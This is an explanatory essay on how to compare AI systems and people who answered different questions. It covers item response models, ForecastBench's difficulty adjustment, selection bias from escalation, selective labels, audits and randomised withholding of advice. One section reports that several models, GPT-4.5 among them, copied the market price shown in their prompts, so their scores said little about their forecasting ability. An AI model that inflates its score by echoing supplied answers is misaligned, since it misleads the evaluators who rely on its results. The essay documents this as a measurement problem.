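Suppose three AIs each answer two of four questions, and an examiner marks every answer out of 100.

| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 | Question 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 70 | – | – | 80 |
| B | – | 80 | 50 | – | 65 |
| C | – | – | 55 | 35 | 45 |

System A has the highest average and system C the lowest. But B beat A by 10 points on question 2, and C beat B by 5 points on question 3, which suggests that C is about 15 points better than A. C's average is low because it had the hardest questions.

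The *two-way model* extends this reasoning to any number of systems and questions. It treats system *i*'s score on question *j* as

*y*ᵢⱼ = *s*ᵢ + *d*ⱼ + *ε*ᵢⱼ

Here *s* is the system's skill, *d* measures how easy the question is, and *ε* is error. The analyst chooses the values that make the errors smallest. Only differences in skill matter, so we can set A's skill to 0. B's skill is then 10, C's is 15, and the *d* values for the four questions are 90, 70, 40 and 20. These numbers reproduce all six scores exactly. On all four questions, A would average 55, B 65 and C 70, which reverses the raw ranking.

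Questions 1 and 4 do not affect the result. Only one AI answered each of them, so the model can attribute any score there to the question.

If B had skipped question 3, C would have no questions in common with the other two systems. C's scores of 55 and 35 would then fit two explanations equally well: a skill of 15 with question values of 40 and 20, or a skill of −20 with question values of 75 and 55. Adding a thousand questions that only C answered would not show which is correct. The comparison therefore requires a looser version of the overlap condition, in which two systems need not share any cases but a chain of shared cases must link them.

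Each comparison in the chain adds error. If luck typically moves a score by 5 points, the gap between two AIs on one shared question is uncertain by about 7 points. The gap between A and C, which depends on two such comparisons, is uncertain by 10 points.

For answers that are simply right or wrong, analysts often use *item response theory*, a family of models that estimate the ability of test takers and the difficulty of questions together. In the simplest version, the Rasch model, the log odds of a right answer are ability minus difficulty:

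log[*p* / (1 − *p*)] = *θ* − *b*

A system has a 50% chance of correctly answering a question whose difficulty *b* equals its ability *θ*, a 73% chance if its ability is one unit above the difficulty, and a 27% chance if it is one unit below. METR's success curve has a similar form, except that difficulty is based on how long the task takes humans.

A common extension multiplies *θ* − *b* by a number *a*, the question's *discrimination*, which measures how sharply the question separates strong systems from weak ones. If discrimination is near zero, perhaps because the answer key is wrong, the question provides almost no information about ability and is useless as a link.

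The two-way model and the Rasch model both assume that the gap between two systems is the same on every question, measured in points in the two-way model and in log odds in the Rasch model. The comparison of A with C relies on this assumption because it requires C's 5-point lead over B on question 3 to hold on question 2 as well.

### Giving each model different questions on purpose

Adaptive tests, which educators developed for human candidates, choose each question according to how well the candidate has done so far. Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025), in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, applied the idea to language models. They took the results of 102 models on six public tests and estimated each question's difficulty and discrimination. When a new model takes a test, a program estimates its ability after every answer and picks the unused question that would be most informative.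 The information from a question is

*a*² *p*(1 − *p*)

where *p* is the model's estimated chance of answering correctly. For a given discrimination this is largest when *p* is 50%, so a right answer tends to bring a harder question and a wrong answer an easier one.

The researchers tried this on six other models, using between 61 and 94 saved copies of each from different stages of its training. To check whether the estimates held beyond one test, they used them to predict how the copies would rank on a second test of the same ability. With ten questions, the predicted rank was off by an average of 20 places when the questions were chosen at random and scored by accuracy, and by 10 when the adaptive method was used. With 500 questions, the average error was 9.1 places for random selection and 8.3 for the adaptive method. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, the adaptive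 method did better than random selection while using a fiftieth as many questions.

Raw accuracy is almost meaningless on an adaptive test, because the program steers each model towards questions that the model would get right about half the time. Strong models get the hard questions, as they do under escalation. Models can still be compared because the program chooses questions using only the model's earlier answers and the difficulty estimates, and the analyst has both.

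However, the estimates go out of date. Questions that none of the 102 models could answer all receive the same maximum difficulty. A new model that is better than all 102 will soon reach these questions, and the test then cannot rank them by difficulty. Hofmann and colleagues recommend updating the estimates regularly with results from newer models.

### Whether difficulty carries over

A question can link two systems only if it is equally difficult for both, apart from their difference in ability. In the previous section, difficulty estimates predicted the Qwen3 models' errors, which suggests that this condition often holds on average. It can fail when the wording of a question changes.

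Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, tested this with translated questions. They gave 102 models 250 mathematics problems in each of 11 languages and estimated the difficulty of every problem separately in each language. Agreement between languages on the order of difficulty was 0.54, on a scale where 1 means an identical order and 0 means no agreement. For six subject areas of a translated version of MMLU, agreement ranged from 0.51 to 0.66 and was higher in science and medicine than in other subjects. Discrimination hardly carried over, with agreement of about 0.18 on the mathematics problems.

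Some pairs of languages agreed on difficulty much better than others, with a correlation of 0.72 between German and Russian but only 0.19 between French and Telugu. A few problems kept nearly the same difficulty rank in every language, while others moved by dozens of places. Dhar and colleagues therefore advise checking individual questions before using them across languages. In the example above, suppose C had received a translation of question 3 that was 10 points easier than the original. Its apparent 5-point lead over B would really be a 5-point deficit, and the gap between C and A would also shift by 10 points.

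The way a test records answers can cause the same problem. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (Takayama and Shimizu, 2026) combined two public leaderboards that had used the same MMLU questions. There were 6,465 models only on the Open LLM Leaderboard, 57 only on HELM, and 22 on both. The Open LLM records contain the probability that a model gave to the correct option, while the HELM records contain only whether its answer was right. A model that gave the correct option a probability of 60% would score 0.6 on the Open LLM Leaderboard and probably 1 on HELM.

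The researchers assumed that each of the 22 shared models had one ability per subject, whichever leaderboard had tested it. This let them place models that were only on HELM, such as an early GPT-4, on the same scale as the thousands of others. But when they estimated the shared models' abilities from each leaderboard separately, the HELM estimates tended to be higher. Much of this gap came from differences in how the leaderboards recorded results. When the researchers converted the probabilities into answers by taking each model's most probable option, average accuracy came much closer to HELM's. The remaining differences varied in size and direction across models and subjects, so no single correction would remove them.

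Some of the questions were also poor links. Of 270 high-school mathematics questions, 121 had an estimated discrimination of zero for these models. The 22 shared models were the only way to see how far the two leaderboards disagreed about the same model. Without them, the combined ranking would have looked just as precise.

### ForecastBench

ForecastBench compares people with AI systems that have answered none of the same questions. Every two weeks it sets 500 yes-or-no questions about the future. Half are *dataset questions*, which a program generates from records such as stock prices and Wikipedia pages. The other half are *market questions*, which come from forecasting platforms such as Polymarket and Metaculus. Each market question already has a crowd forecast, which serves as its market price.

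The human standard comes from 39 *superforecasters*, people who had forecast very accurately in earlier tournaments. They answered one set of questions in July 2024. Later AI systems cannot fairly take the same set, because the outcomes are now known and may be in their training data. The superforecasters have not answered any later set on the leaderboard.

The benchmark scores each forecast by its squared error, the *Brier score*, which is (*f* − *o*)², where *f* is the forecast probability and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if not. Lower scores are better. As long as everyone answered the same questions, the organisers could compare plain averages. *How well can large language models predict the future?* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, October 2025) introduced the difficulty-adjusted score that later replaced these averages. The method differs for the two kinds of question.

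For dataset questions, the organisers use the two-way model. They estimate each question's difficulty from the errors of the systems that answered it, then subtract that difficulty from each system's error. GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025, answered none of the questions that the superforecasters answered, so the comparison between them depends on other systems. Bastani and colleagues acknowledge that it is "fully extrapolated through intermediate models".

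Such a chain can be biased if the accuracy of the models linking it changes over time. A model's knowledge stops at its training cutoff, so a model from 2024 may forecast the events of 2026 less well than it forecast those of 2024. The two-way model would then overestimate the difficulty of the 2026 questions and the skill of newer systems. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), an outside analysis of the benchmark's code and data, reports that the organisers limit this bias by leaving a model out of the difficulty estimates once it is more than a year past its training cutoff. But this means that no single model can link July 2024 to the summer of 2026.

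For market questions, the main leaderboard takes the market's own squared error as the difficulty. If *m* is the market price on the day forecasts are due, the adjusted score is

(*f* − *o*)² − (*m* − *o*)²

Suppose the market price is 70%, a system forecasts 80% and the event happens. The market's squared error is 0.09 and the system's is 0.04, so the system's adjusted score is −0.05. A forecaster who exactly matched the market would score 0. No chain of models is needed, because the market price serves as a forecast for every question. But the comparison between people in 2024 and AI in 2026 assumes that the market was equally hard to beat in both years.

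The organisers finally convert the result into the *Brier Index*, which Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds, in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, define as

(1 − √*b*) × 100

where *b* is the adjusted Brier score after adding back the average difficulty. Always answering 50% gives an index of 50, and perfect foresight gives 100. On market questions in August 2026, the superforecasters' adjusted score was −0.0173 and the average difficulty was 0.0769. This gives *b* = 0.0596 and an index of 75.6. The overall score is the average of the indices for the two kinds of question.

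Dominus reports that the organisers tested the adjustment on simulated forecasters whose true skill they knew. The adjusted scores had a correlation of 0.91 with true skill, compared with 0.64 for plain Brier scores.

### Where people and AI stand

The superforecasters held a clear lead until recently. In October 2025 their adjusted Brier score was 0.081, and the best model's was 0.101. When the Brier Index was introduced in March 2026, they scored 70.6 overall, and the best AI systems scored 67.9.

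The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs ForecastBench, reported in July that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters (*AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*). The best system, from Cassi AI, searches for current information and combines the forecasts of several models. It was one of the first to rank above the superforecasters on market questions, which more often call for judgement about one-off events. A test of the hypothesis that Cassi's system and the superforecasters were equally accurate gave a *p*-value of 0.41, so the data were compatible with equal accuracy or with a modest lead for either side.

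Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, had objected to such comparisons even while its forecasters were ahead. In *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*, published in April, it called the comparison "extrapolated, not head-to-head". It also argued that AI developers now know what kinds of dataset question to expect, which the superforecasters did not, and that the superforecasters had worked individually and under severe time pressure. In *Not So Fast*, its reply to the July announcement, it complained that improving machines are being compared with a human score that stays fixed.

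The company has a commercial reason to doubt that AI has caught up, but the organisers accept its main point. The Forecasting Research Institute cautions that the extrapolation "grows less reliable over time". The objections about time pressure and teamwork concern whether the 2024 scores reflect superforecasters' best performance, and even a perfect adjustment for difficulty would not resolve them.

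Both sides want a new contest, and the institute announced another round with superforecasters for autumn 2026. But in mid-November, Alexander (2026) was still citing the July results in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* as evidence that AI equals or beats top human forecasters.

A contest run by the forecasting platform Metaculus avoids the extrapolation by giving people and bots the same questions. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that a team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a difference that could easily be chance (*p* = 0.935). In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had led by 20 points. Metaculus used different forecasters from Good Judgment's, but the result makes parity on ForecastBench more believable.

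ForecastBench's published index does not reliably show how the gap has changed. The figures below are for market questions, and the last column shows the score a forecaster would have received by submitting the market price on the due date.

| | Superforecasters | Best AI | Market price |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | 80.3 | 75.8 | 76.3 |
| August 2026 | 75.6 | 76.6 | 72.3 |

The superforecasters appear to have lost nearly 5 points, although they made no new forecasts. Dominus traces the fall to the average difficulty that the organisers add back, which rose by 37% as more questions resolved. The superforecasters' adjusted score stayed at about −0.0173. The best AI's index rose by less than a point, but this understates its progress. It scored slightly below the market price in April and more than 4 points above it by August.

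### Copying the market price

On the main leaderboard, AI systems can see a market price for each market question, usually from ten days before forecasts are due. Bastani and colleagues found that several models copied this price. GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices in its prompts, and 26 of its 122 forecasts matched them exactly. The researchers concluded that GPT-4.5's score revealed little about its ability.

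Dominus used 423,396 forecasts on resolved questions to calculate what a system would score by copying the price given in its instructions. In August, that score would have been 70.9. Of the 273 entries on the leaderboard, 204 scored no better. A reader might take a score of 68 as a sign of fairly good judgement, even though the system would have scored higher by submitting the price it was given.

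To measure how much of a score can come from the price, the organisers run their own test models twice on the same questions, with and without it. The typical score was 51.5 without the price, barely better than always answering 50%, and 68.1 with it, still below the score from simply copying the price. The models had no search tools, so a specialised system would probably score higher than 51.5 without the price.

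Copying the market price cannot explain the top scores. A system that looked up the latest price on the due date would score 72.3, and Cassi's system scored 76.6. The superforecasters also had the price, and at least one of them wrote that it seemed about right. For both people and AI, the market score measures how much a forecaster adds to the price.

By that standard, most entries add nothing. Dominus tested 527 of them against the price on the due date, a more recent price than the one they had been shown. After a correction for the number of tests, 442 were significantly worse than the price and none was significantly better. Without the correction, Cassi's system and the superforecasters were both significantly better. Dominus argues that the uncorrected test is fair for these two because other people had singled them out beforehand. This argument is more convincing for the superforecasters,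 who were the human standard from the start, than for Cassi's system, which drew attention because it had scored well on largely the same questions.

Measuring difficulty by the market's error also overrates the average forecaster on sets of questions where that error is large. When the market's error on a question is higher by 0.10, the average forecaster's is higher by only about 0.07, contrary to the two-way assumption that difficulty affects everyone equally. This has little effect on the superforecasters' score, because strong forecasters show less of this pattern and the superforecasters' questions were not unusual enough to make much difference. Dominus estimates that correcting for their mix of questions would move their adjusted score from −0.0173 to −0.0179.

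The organisers told Dominus that the price on the due date is the right standard for the main leaderboard because systems there may use tools and could look it up. A second leaderboard withholds the price and uses the two-way model for market questions as well, but the organisers plan to retire it. Dominus has asked them to mark the copier's score on the main leaderboard so that readers can see how far above or below it each system scores.

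### Why escalation breaks the link

All these models assume that, given a system's skill and a question's difficulty, knowing that the system received the question doesn't help predict whether it will be right. ForecastBench comes close to meeting this condition because the date determines which questions a system gets. Under escalation, however, a case often reaches the second system because the first one had trouble with it.

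Suppose two AIs are equally good and make their mistakes independently. The first answers 1,000 equally hard cases and gets 700 right. Staff notice the 300 mistakes and send those cases to the second AI, which gets 210 right. Both have a raw accuracy of 70%, which is a fair comparison. The two-way model, however, can compare them only on the 300 cases both answered, which excludes every case the first AI got right. The first scored 0% on those 300 cases and the second 70%, so the model would estimate that the second AI is 70 percentage points better.

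Staff rarely catch every mistake, and many cases go to the second system because of doubt rather than a known error. This reduces the bias, but it still favours whichever system comes second.

Hospitals often have no shared cases, since each patient is different and may be seen by only one AI. An analyst then has to treat similar cases as if they were the same question. Suppose two equally good AIs read chest scans in different hospitals. The first hospital sends its AI every scan, and the AI is right on 80%. The second sends only the scans that look odd to its doctors, who do not record why, and its AI is right on 60%. If the scans have the same recorded features, the analyst's model will count the 20-point gap as a difference in skill. Any other system that can be compared with the first hospital's AI only through the second's will be underrated by the same amount.

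A hospital could make the two AIs comparable by sending both the same random sample of its cases. Without such a sample, the comparison depends on the analyst's assumptions about the doctors' unrecorded reasons for choosing which cases to send to each AI.

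## When the reasons for escalation were not recorded

So far, the clinic's doctors have chosen at random which hard cases to send to the AI. Real doctors would be more likely to keep the hard cases they recognise and escalate the ones that puzzle them. Suppose they are right on 90% of the 40 hard cases they keep, but would be right on only 52.5% of the 160 they escalate. Their accuracy across all 200 would still be 60%, and the AI is still right on 70% of the hard cases it receives.

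| | Cases | Doctors' accuracy | AI's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard cases the doctors keep | 40 | 90% | not observed |
| Hard cases the doctors escalate | 160 | 52.5% (not observed) | 70% |

The clinic labelled all 200 cases "hard" and did not record which ones puzzled the doctors. An analyst who standardises by that label will take 90% as the doctors' accuracy on hard cases. The analyst will then estimate accuracy on the full mix at 96.4% for the doctors and 93.2% for the AI, although the AI is 17.5 points more accurate than the doctors on the hard cases it receives. The doctors' true accuracy on the full mix is 90.4%. If the AI is right on 99% of all routine cases, it would match that figure even if it got all of the doctors' 40 hard cases wrong.

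Indirect standardisation fails in the same way. The doctors appear to err on 10% of hard cases, so the analyst expects them to make 16.4 errors on the AI's cases. The AI makes 48.2, so the ratio of its errors to the expected number is 2.94. If the analyst used the number of errors the doctors would really have made on those cases, the ratio would be 0.63. A manager who withdrew the AI because of either method's result would get about 28 more wrong answers a month.

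### Selective labels

The analyst doesn't know what the doctors would have answered on the cases they escalated, and often nobody learns the correct answer either. A bank finds out whether an applicant would repay a loan only if it lends the money, and a hospital finds out whether a lump is cancer only if someone orders a biopsy. Computer scientists call this the *selective labels* problem, because the outcome is known only for cases that someone chose to act on.

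D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes meeting the problem as a graduate student while advising a company that made very small loans. The company wanted to know whether an AI would have decided past applications better than its loan officers had. When the AI would have refused a loan that an officer had approved, the repayment records showed which of them was right. But when the AI would have approved a loan that an officer had refused, there was no repayment record, so the company couldn't check the AI's decision.

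D'Amour also notes that an analyst can run an AI on old cases but cannot find out how an officer who had help would have decided without that help. The officer may also have relied on impressions that never went into the file, whereas the AI's inputs are usually all on record.

The problem is common wherever organisations screen people in or out. According to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025), evaluators rarely have a representative sample of the people a system will be used on. This can matter legally because the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk systems to reach an appropriate level of accuracy. Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026) warn in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* that accuracy figures based only on observed outcomes may be wrong. For example, a figure may be too high if judges denied bail to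 many people who would not have reoffended.

### What the records show without any assumptions

The most cautious approach is to calculate the lowest and highest possible accuracy. The clinic's AI received 180 of 1,000 cases and was right on 131.8 of them, or 73.2%. Its accuracy on the full caseload could be anywhere from 13%, if it would have been wrong on all of the other 820, to 95%, if it would have been right on all of them. Ten more years of the same kind of records would not narrow this range, because the uncertainty comes from the missing cases and not from chance.

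The same calculation puts the doctors between 80% and 98%. The two ranges overlap, so the records alone can't show which is better on the full caseload.

The difference between two error rates can have a narrower range than their separate ranges suggest. Suppose loan officers refuse 300 of 1,000 applications, and the AI would refuse 250 of the same ones. Whether or not each of those 250 people would have repaid a loan, the AI and the officers are either both right or both wrong, so these cases don't affect the difference. The uncertainty comes only from the other 50, on which the AI could make anywhere from 50 fewer mistakes than the officers to 50 more. The difference therefore has a range of 10 percentage points.

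In Ben-Michael and colleagues' Wisconsin bail trial, the judge decided some randomly chosen hearings without the algorithm's recommendation. In 9.4% of those hearings, the judge required cash bail although the algorithm would have released the person. These hearings alone would place the difference between the judge and the algorithm only within a range about 19 points wide.

Combining both arms of such a trial narrows the range. Suppose the AI would approve 600 of every 1,000 loan applicants, and the lender randomly assigns applicants to strict or lenient officers. Of every 600 applicants the AI would approve, the strict officers approve 420 who repay and 10 who default, while the lenient officers approve 400 who repay and 60 who default. Because the two groups of applicants differ only by chance, at least 420 of the 600 would repay and at least 60 would default. That leaves 120 in doubt,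 compared with 140 from the lenient officers' results alone.

An analyst can sometimes choose between systems without knowing how accurate either one is. Liu and colleagues study algorithms that make yes-or-no decisions about two groups of people, and they judge fairness by how similar the groups' rates of favourable decisions are. In some cases they can prove from the records that an existing algorithm is not among the best available, whatever the missing outcomes are. They can then construct a replacement that, for any set of missing outcomes, is more accurate for both groups and no less fair.

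### Adding outside knowledge

An analyst can use outside facts to rule out the absurd possibilities in a worst-case range. Balachandar, Garg and Pierson (2024), in *Domain Constraints Improve Risk Prediction When Outcome Data Is Missing*, studied breast cancer among 54,746 British women aged 45 or under. About 51% of them had a mammogram in the following ten years, and 3% of those tested were diagnosed. The overall rate would be about 1.5% if none of the untested women had cancer and about 50% if all of them did.

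The true rate is near 2%, according to public health statistics, so about 1% of the untested women must have had cancer, a third of the rate among those tested. This greatly restricts what a model can plausibly assume about the untested women, though it doesn't show which of them had cancer. Balachandar and colleagues also propose assuming that some recorded features, such as height, affect who gets tested only through the risk of disease. In simulations, each of these constraints generally made the model's estimates more precise and more accurate.

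The clinic may have a similar fact in its own files. If its doctors got 60% of hard cases right before the AI arrived, we would expect them to get 120 of this month's 200 right. They got 36 of the 40 they kept right, so they would probably have got about 84 of the other 160 right, which is the 52.5% that nobody observed. This assumes that neither the doctors nor the cases have changed since the AI arrived. The estimate would be less reliable after a year or two, because the doctors may have lost practice at the cases they now send to the AI.

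Without such a fact, an analyst can still assume that the unseen cases are not too different from the seen ones. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) develops methods in which the analyst limits how far average outcomes can differ between selected and unselected cases with the same recorded features, then reports the resulting range. For the clinic, suppose the AI's accuracy on the cases it did not receive is within 10 percentage points of its accuracy on received cases with the same label. Its accuracy on the full caseload would then be between 85% and 94%, instead of 13% to 95%.

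The 10 points are a judgement, so it helps to work out how large the difference would have to be to reverse a conclusion. The doctors are right on 90% of the hard cases they keep, and the AI is right on 70% of those it receives. If the doctors' accuracy would be more than 20 points lower on the escalated cases than on the hard cases they keep, the AI is better on the escalated cases. The doctors can say whether a difference that large is likely. Here the true difference is 37.5 points.

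### Why weighting does not solve the problem

Weighting by escalation probability gives a single figure instead of a range, but it depends on a much stronger assumption. Among cases with the same recorded features, the ones doctors escalate must be no harder or easier than the ones they keep. Statisticians call this assumption *missing at random*.

In the clinic this is false, and weighting reproduces the original mistake. The doctors keep 40 of the 200 hard cases, so each one counts as five. Their 36 right answers become 180 out of 200, or 90%, and their accuracy on the full mix again comes out at 96.4%. The doubly robust estimate gives the same figure. Its regression correctly predicts 90% accuracy on the hard cases the doctors kept, and its escalation model correctly gives an 80% escalation rate for hard cases. The method protects against errors in one of these models, but here both fit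 the records perfectly, and the records omit the reasons for escalation.

One easy improvement is to have doctors rate how sure they are of every case before deciding whether to escalate it. The analyst could then compare the AI with the doctors on similarly puzzling cases. But the doctors might escalate every case they rated as puzzling. The reason for escalation would then be on record, but there would be no overlap, because the doctors would have kept no puzzling cases for comparison.

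A fixed rule has the same effect. If a hospital sends the AI every scan that scores above 70 and no others, no weighting can make those scans represent the rest. Hospitals often use such rules. *Measuring Model Performance in the Presence of an Intervention* (Chen, Sjoding and Wiens) gives the example of hospitals that offer extra help after discharge to every patient who scores above 10 on a standard index of readmission risk.

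The doubly robust method can still appear to work under a fixed rule. Choe and colleagues tested it on two image classifiers that shared the same underlying model, so their true accuracy was identical. One declined to answer when its confidence was below 80%, and the other when it was below 50%. The method correctly found no difference. The researchers say this happened because the two classifiers declined many of the same images and would have scored about equally on those they declined. An analyst who could not see the hidden answers could not have known this.

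Choe and colleagues note that the method can also be applied to a cascade, in which a small model answers easy questions and passes the rest to a large one. If escalation does involve some chance, and the analyst has every input that affects it, the analyst can estimate how accurate each model would be if it answered every question.

### Comparing cases at the threshold

When a fixed rule escalates cases based on a score, a regression discontinuity design can compare cases just above and below the cutoff, as Palomba and colleagues did for AI systems that defer to people. This works despite some unrecorded differences between cases, because the score alone decides who answers and nothing else should change abruptly at the cutoff. The comparison would not be reliable if doctors overrode the rule for borderline patients they were worried about.

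The method is useful when the AI's answers to the deferred cases are unavailable. Palomba and colleagues suggest this could happen if the model is expensive to run or its owner does not want to reveal those answers to an outside auditor. The method also works when a hospital has added an AI to a process run by doctors and nobody knows what the doctors would have said about the cases the AI handled.

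But the result holds only near the cutoff, and it can reverse when the cutoff moves. On Palomba and colleagues' artificial data, people were much less accurate than the AI on borderline cases when the AI's coverage was 20%, but about 48 points more accurate when it was 60%. Each result would help someone decide whether to move that cutoff slightly, but it doesn't show whether people or the AI are better overall, or how either would do on cases far from the cutoff.

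The method also needs many borderline cases, and most of the estimates on real data were inconclusive. An exception was a system that left 90% of the posts in a hate-speech dataset to the AI. At its cutoff, people were about 35 points more accurate than the AI, so it would have done better to send somewhat more posts to people.

### The hospital rota in Linz

Sometimes an accident of scheduling decides who handles a case. Pruckner and Schober (2026), in *Evaluating hospital performance*, found an example in Linz, Austria, where four hospitals take turns admitting acute patients. Each day one hospital is mainly responsible, or two smaller hospitals share the duty, with one taking most of the men and the other most of the women. Ambulances follow the rota, and a patient who has a heart attack does not choose which hospital is on duty that day. The rota repeats every three weeks and gives each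 hospital every day of the week once.

The rota is not binding. A doctor may, for example, readmit a former patient on another hospital's day, so comparing the patients in each hospital would bring back some of the selection. Pruckner and Schober instead compared patients by the day they fell ill, using what economists call an *instrumental variable*. Suppose a city had two hospitals and its rota determined which one 45% of patients went to. If readmissions were 0.9 percentage points higher on the second hospital's days, the analyst would divide 0.9 by 0.45 and conclude that going there raised the chance of readmission by 2 points for the patients whose hospital depended on the rota.

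The researchers used 122,286 admissions for conditions that can rarely wait, such as pneumonia and heart attacks. They compared the rota's results with those from ordinary risk adjustment. The table shows each hospital's difference from hospital A in percentage points. The basic adjustment covers diagnosis, age, sex and year. The full adjustment adds other illnesses, education, occupation, wages, emergency transport and length of stay.

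| | Basic adjustment | Full adjustment | Rota |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readmission within 30 days, hospital B | −1.0 | −2.1 | −1.3 |
| Readmission within 30 days, hospital C | +3.4 | +5.1 | −0.2 |
| Readmission within 30 days, hospital D | +7.7 | +7.6 | +0.4 |
| Death within 30 days, hospital B | +1.1 | +0.6 | +1.3 |
| Death within 30 days, hospital C | +0.3 | +0.3 | 0.0 |
| Death within 30 days, hospital D | −1.2 | −1.7 | −0.9 |

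With ordinary adjustment, hospital D appears to have a serious problem with readmissions, since hospital A's rate is only 23%. The comparison based on the rota shows almost no difference between them. Adjusting for more patient information did not help, and moved hospital C's figure further from the rota's. For deaths, the adjusted figures were much closer to the rota's. Pruckner and Schober suggest that hospital records partly capture how ill a patient is, which affects the risk of death, but contain little about the patient's home or whether they take their medicine, which affect readmission.

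The rota's estimates are limited too, because they apply only to patients whose hospital the rota decided. This excludes planned operations and most people who would have gone to the same hospital on any day. The estimates are also about half as precise as the adjusted figures. But in a broader sample of 486,794 admissions, the rota's estimate of readmissions was 2.3 points higher at hospital C than at hospital A, so the hospitals may not be identical.

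A clinic could look for similar accidents. If patients see whichever doctor is on duty, and one doctor escalates three times as many cases as another, an analyst could compare all of one doctor's patients with all of the other's. But this assumes that the two doctors are otherwise equally good. A failure that takes the AI offline for a day may be a better experiment, if it is unrelated to how many patients are waiting or how ill they are.

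### Running the AI silently

A clinic that controls its own system can run the AI on every case without showing anyone its answers. This is called *silent running*, and it removes the selection from the AI's side of the comparison. In the clinic example, it would provide the missing figures for the AI's accuracy on the 780 routine cases and 40 hard ones that the doctors keep. Because nobody sees the answers, they can't influence the doctors or the patients' outcomes.

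The doctors' accuracy on the 160 hard cases they escalate is still unknown. To measure it, they would have to write down their own answer to each case before seeing the AI's. This takes little extra work, but a doctor who knows that help is coming may put less thought into a first answer than into a final one.

Silent running is easiest for an AI that reads scans or other standard records. With a chatbot, the doctor writes a question, picks out the relevant facts and may ask a follow-up. Doctors don't usually write questions about cases they have already settled, so someone would have to compose them. The chatbot might be more or less accurate on these questions than on those from doctors who wanted an answer.

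The clinic must also decide in advance what to do if the silent AI appears to detect a cancer that a doctor has missed. Ignoring the finding could harm the patient, but acting on it means the AI is no longer silent. A reasonable compromise is for a second doctor to review the most serious disagreements after the first has made a decision, and for the analyst to use the first doctor's original decision.

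Silent running still requires someone to establish the correct answer for each case. If the clinic orders confirming tests only for patients its doctors are worried about, many of the AI's answers can't be checked.

### Random audits

Checking every case is expensive, and a random sample is usually enough. The clinic could send the AI a known share of the cases its doctors would otherwise keep, chosen at random, and have a specialist establish the right answer to each. If it audits one kept case in ten, each audited case counts as ten. These weights are correct because the clinic set the probability itself, unaffected by any doctor's hunch.

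The uncertainty is easy to calculate. If the AI's accuracy is *p* and the audit covers *n* cases, the standard error, which is the typical size of the error due to chance, is

√[*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*]

With 400 audited cases and an accuracy of 95%, the standard error is √(0.95 × 0.05 / 400), or about 1.1 percentage points, so the true figure would probably lie within about 2 points of the estimate. The clinic keeps 820 cases a month, so auditing a tenth of them would reach 400 in about five months. Halving the standard error would require 1,600 audited cases.

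If the AI got 95% of these 400 cases right, its accuracy on the full caseload would be (0.18 × 73.2%) + (0.82 × 95%), or about 91%, give or take 2 points. Without the audit, the clinic could say only that it was between 13% and 95%.

A simple random sample would be less informative about the hard cases that doctors keep, because only about 20 of the 400 would be hard. An accuracy of 70% on 20 cases has a standard error of about 10 points. The clinic could audit all of the hard cases it keeps and only some of the routine ones, then weight each group's accuracy by that group's share of the cases kept.

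Comparing the AI with the doctors on the same audited cases is more precise than using two separate samples. With separate samples of 400, both at 95% accuracy, the difference has a standard error of about 1.5 points. If both answer the same 400 cases, and exactly one of them is right in 20 of those cases, the standard error falls to about 1.1 points, because the cases that both get right add no noise to the comparison.

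Most of the cost is likely to be the specialist's time. At 15 minutes a case, 400 cases would take 100 hours. A clinic could save time by auditing only the cases where the AI and the doctor disagree. That is enough to compare them, because when a case has only one right answer, they are either both right or both wrong if they agree. But it would miss the cases where they agree on a wrong answer, so it can't measure how accurate either of them is.

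### Withholding advice at random

To measure directly how the doctors would do on the cases that puzzle them, evaluators can withhold the AI's advice on a random share of escalated cases and let the doctors finish those alone. An audit of the cases the doctors kept does not measure this.

Suppose the clinic withholds one AI answer in five, so that the doctors settle about 32 puzzling hard cases a month without help. After three months, the doctors would have settled 96 with an accuracy of about 52.5% (standard error about 5 points), and the AI would have answered 384 with an accuracy of about 70% (standard error about 2 points). The 17.5-point gap would be clear by then, and the clinic could correct the mistaken conclusion that the doctors are better.

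The AI is better on these cases, so the doctors would make between five and six extra mistakes a month on them, or about 17 over the three months. Withdrawing the AI because of the misleading adjusted figures would cause 28 extra mistakes a month for as long as it stayed withdrawn.

Corbin and colleagues' models advise clinicians against blood tests with predictable results. When clinicians follow the advice, the easiest results never enter the record, so the researchers evaluated the models by withholding some alerts at random. They simulated the missing results using 10,000 real orders for each of three blood tests, discarding the result whenever a model would have issued an alert. They then withheld a random 5% of the alerts, kept the results of those tests, and counted each result 20 times.

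The weighted estimates recovered the models' true performance at every alert threshold the researchers tried. They were also accurate on average when the researchers withheld anywhere from 1% to 99% of alerts. The estimates were less certain when fewer alerts were withheld, because at 1% each result from a withheld alert counts 100 times.

Clinicians sometimes ignore alerts and order the test anyway, so a hospital would have some results even if it withheld no alerts. Clinicians may override an alert because of something about the patient that isn't in the record, so using these results would bring back selection for unrecorded reasons. Corbin and colleagues therefore treat those results as missing and use only those from randomly withheld alerts. They tested the method on past records and not with clinicians at work, who might behave differently if they knew that some alerts would not appear.

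The trial by Jabbour and colleagues gives some reason to expect that. Clinicians who saw a message in place of an AI's prediction missed more of the treatments that patients needed. Doctors whose request for advice goes unanswered should therefore know that this was decided at random and had nothing to do with the patient.

Withholding advice is easiest to justify ethically when nobody knows whether the advice helps, and hardest when there is good evidence that it prevents serious harm. A clinic can exempt emergencies, withhold advice only where a mistake can be corrected later, and stop as soon as it is clear whether the advice helps. However, the results will not apply to the cases it exempts.

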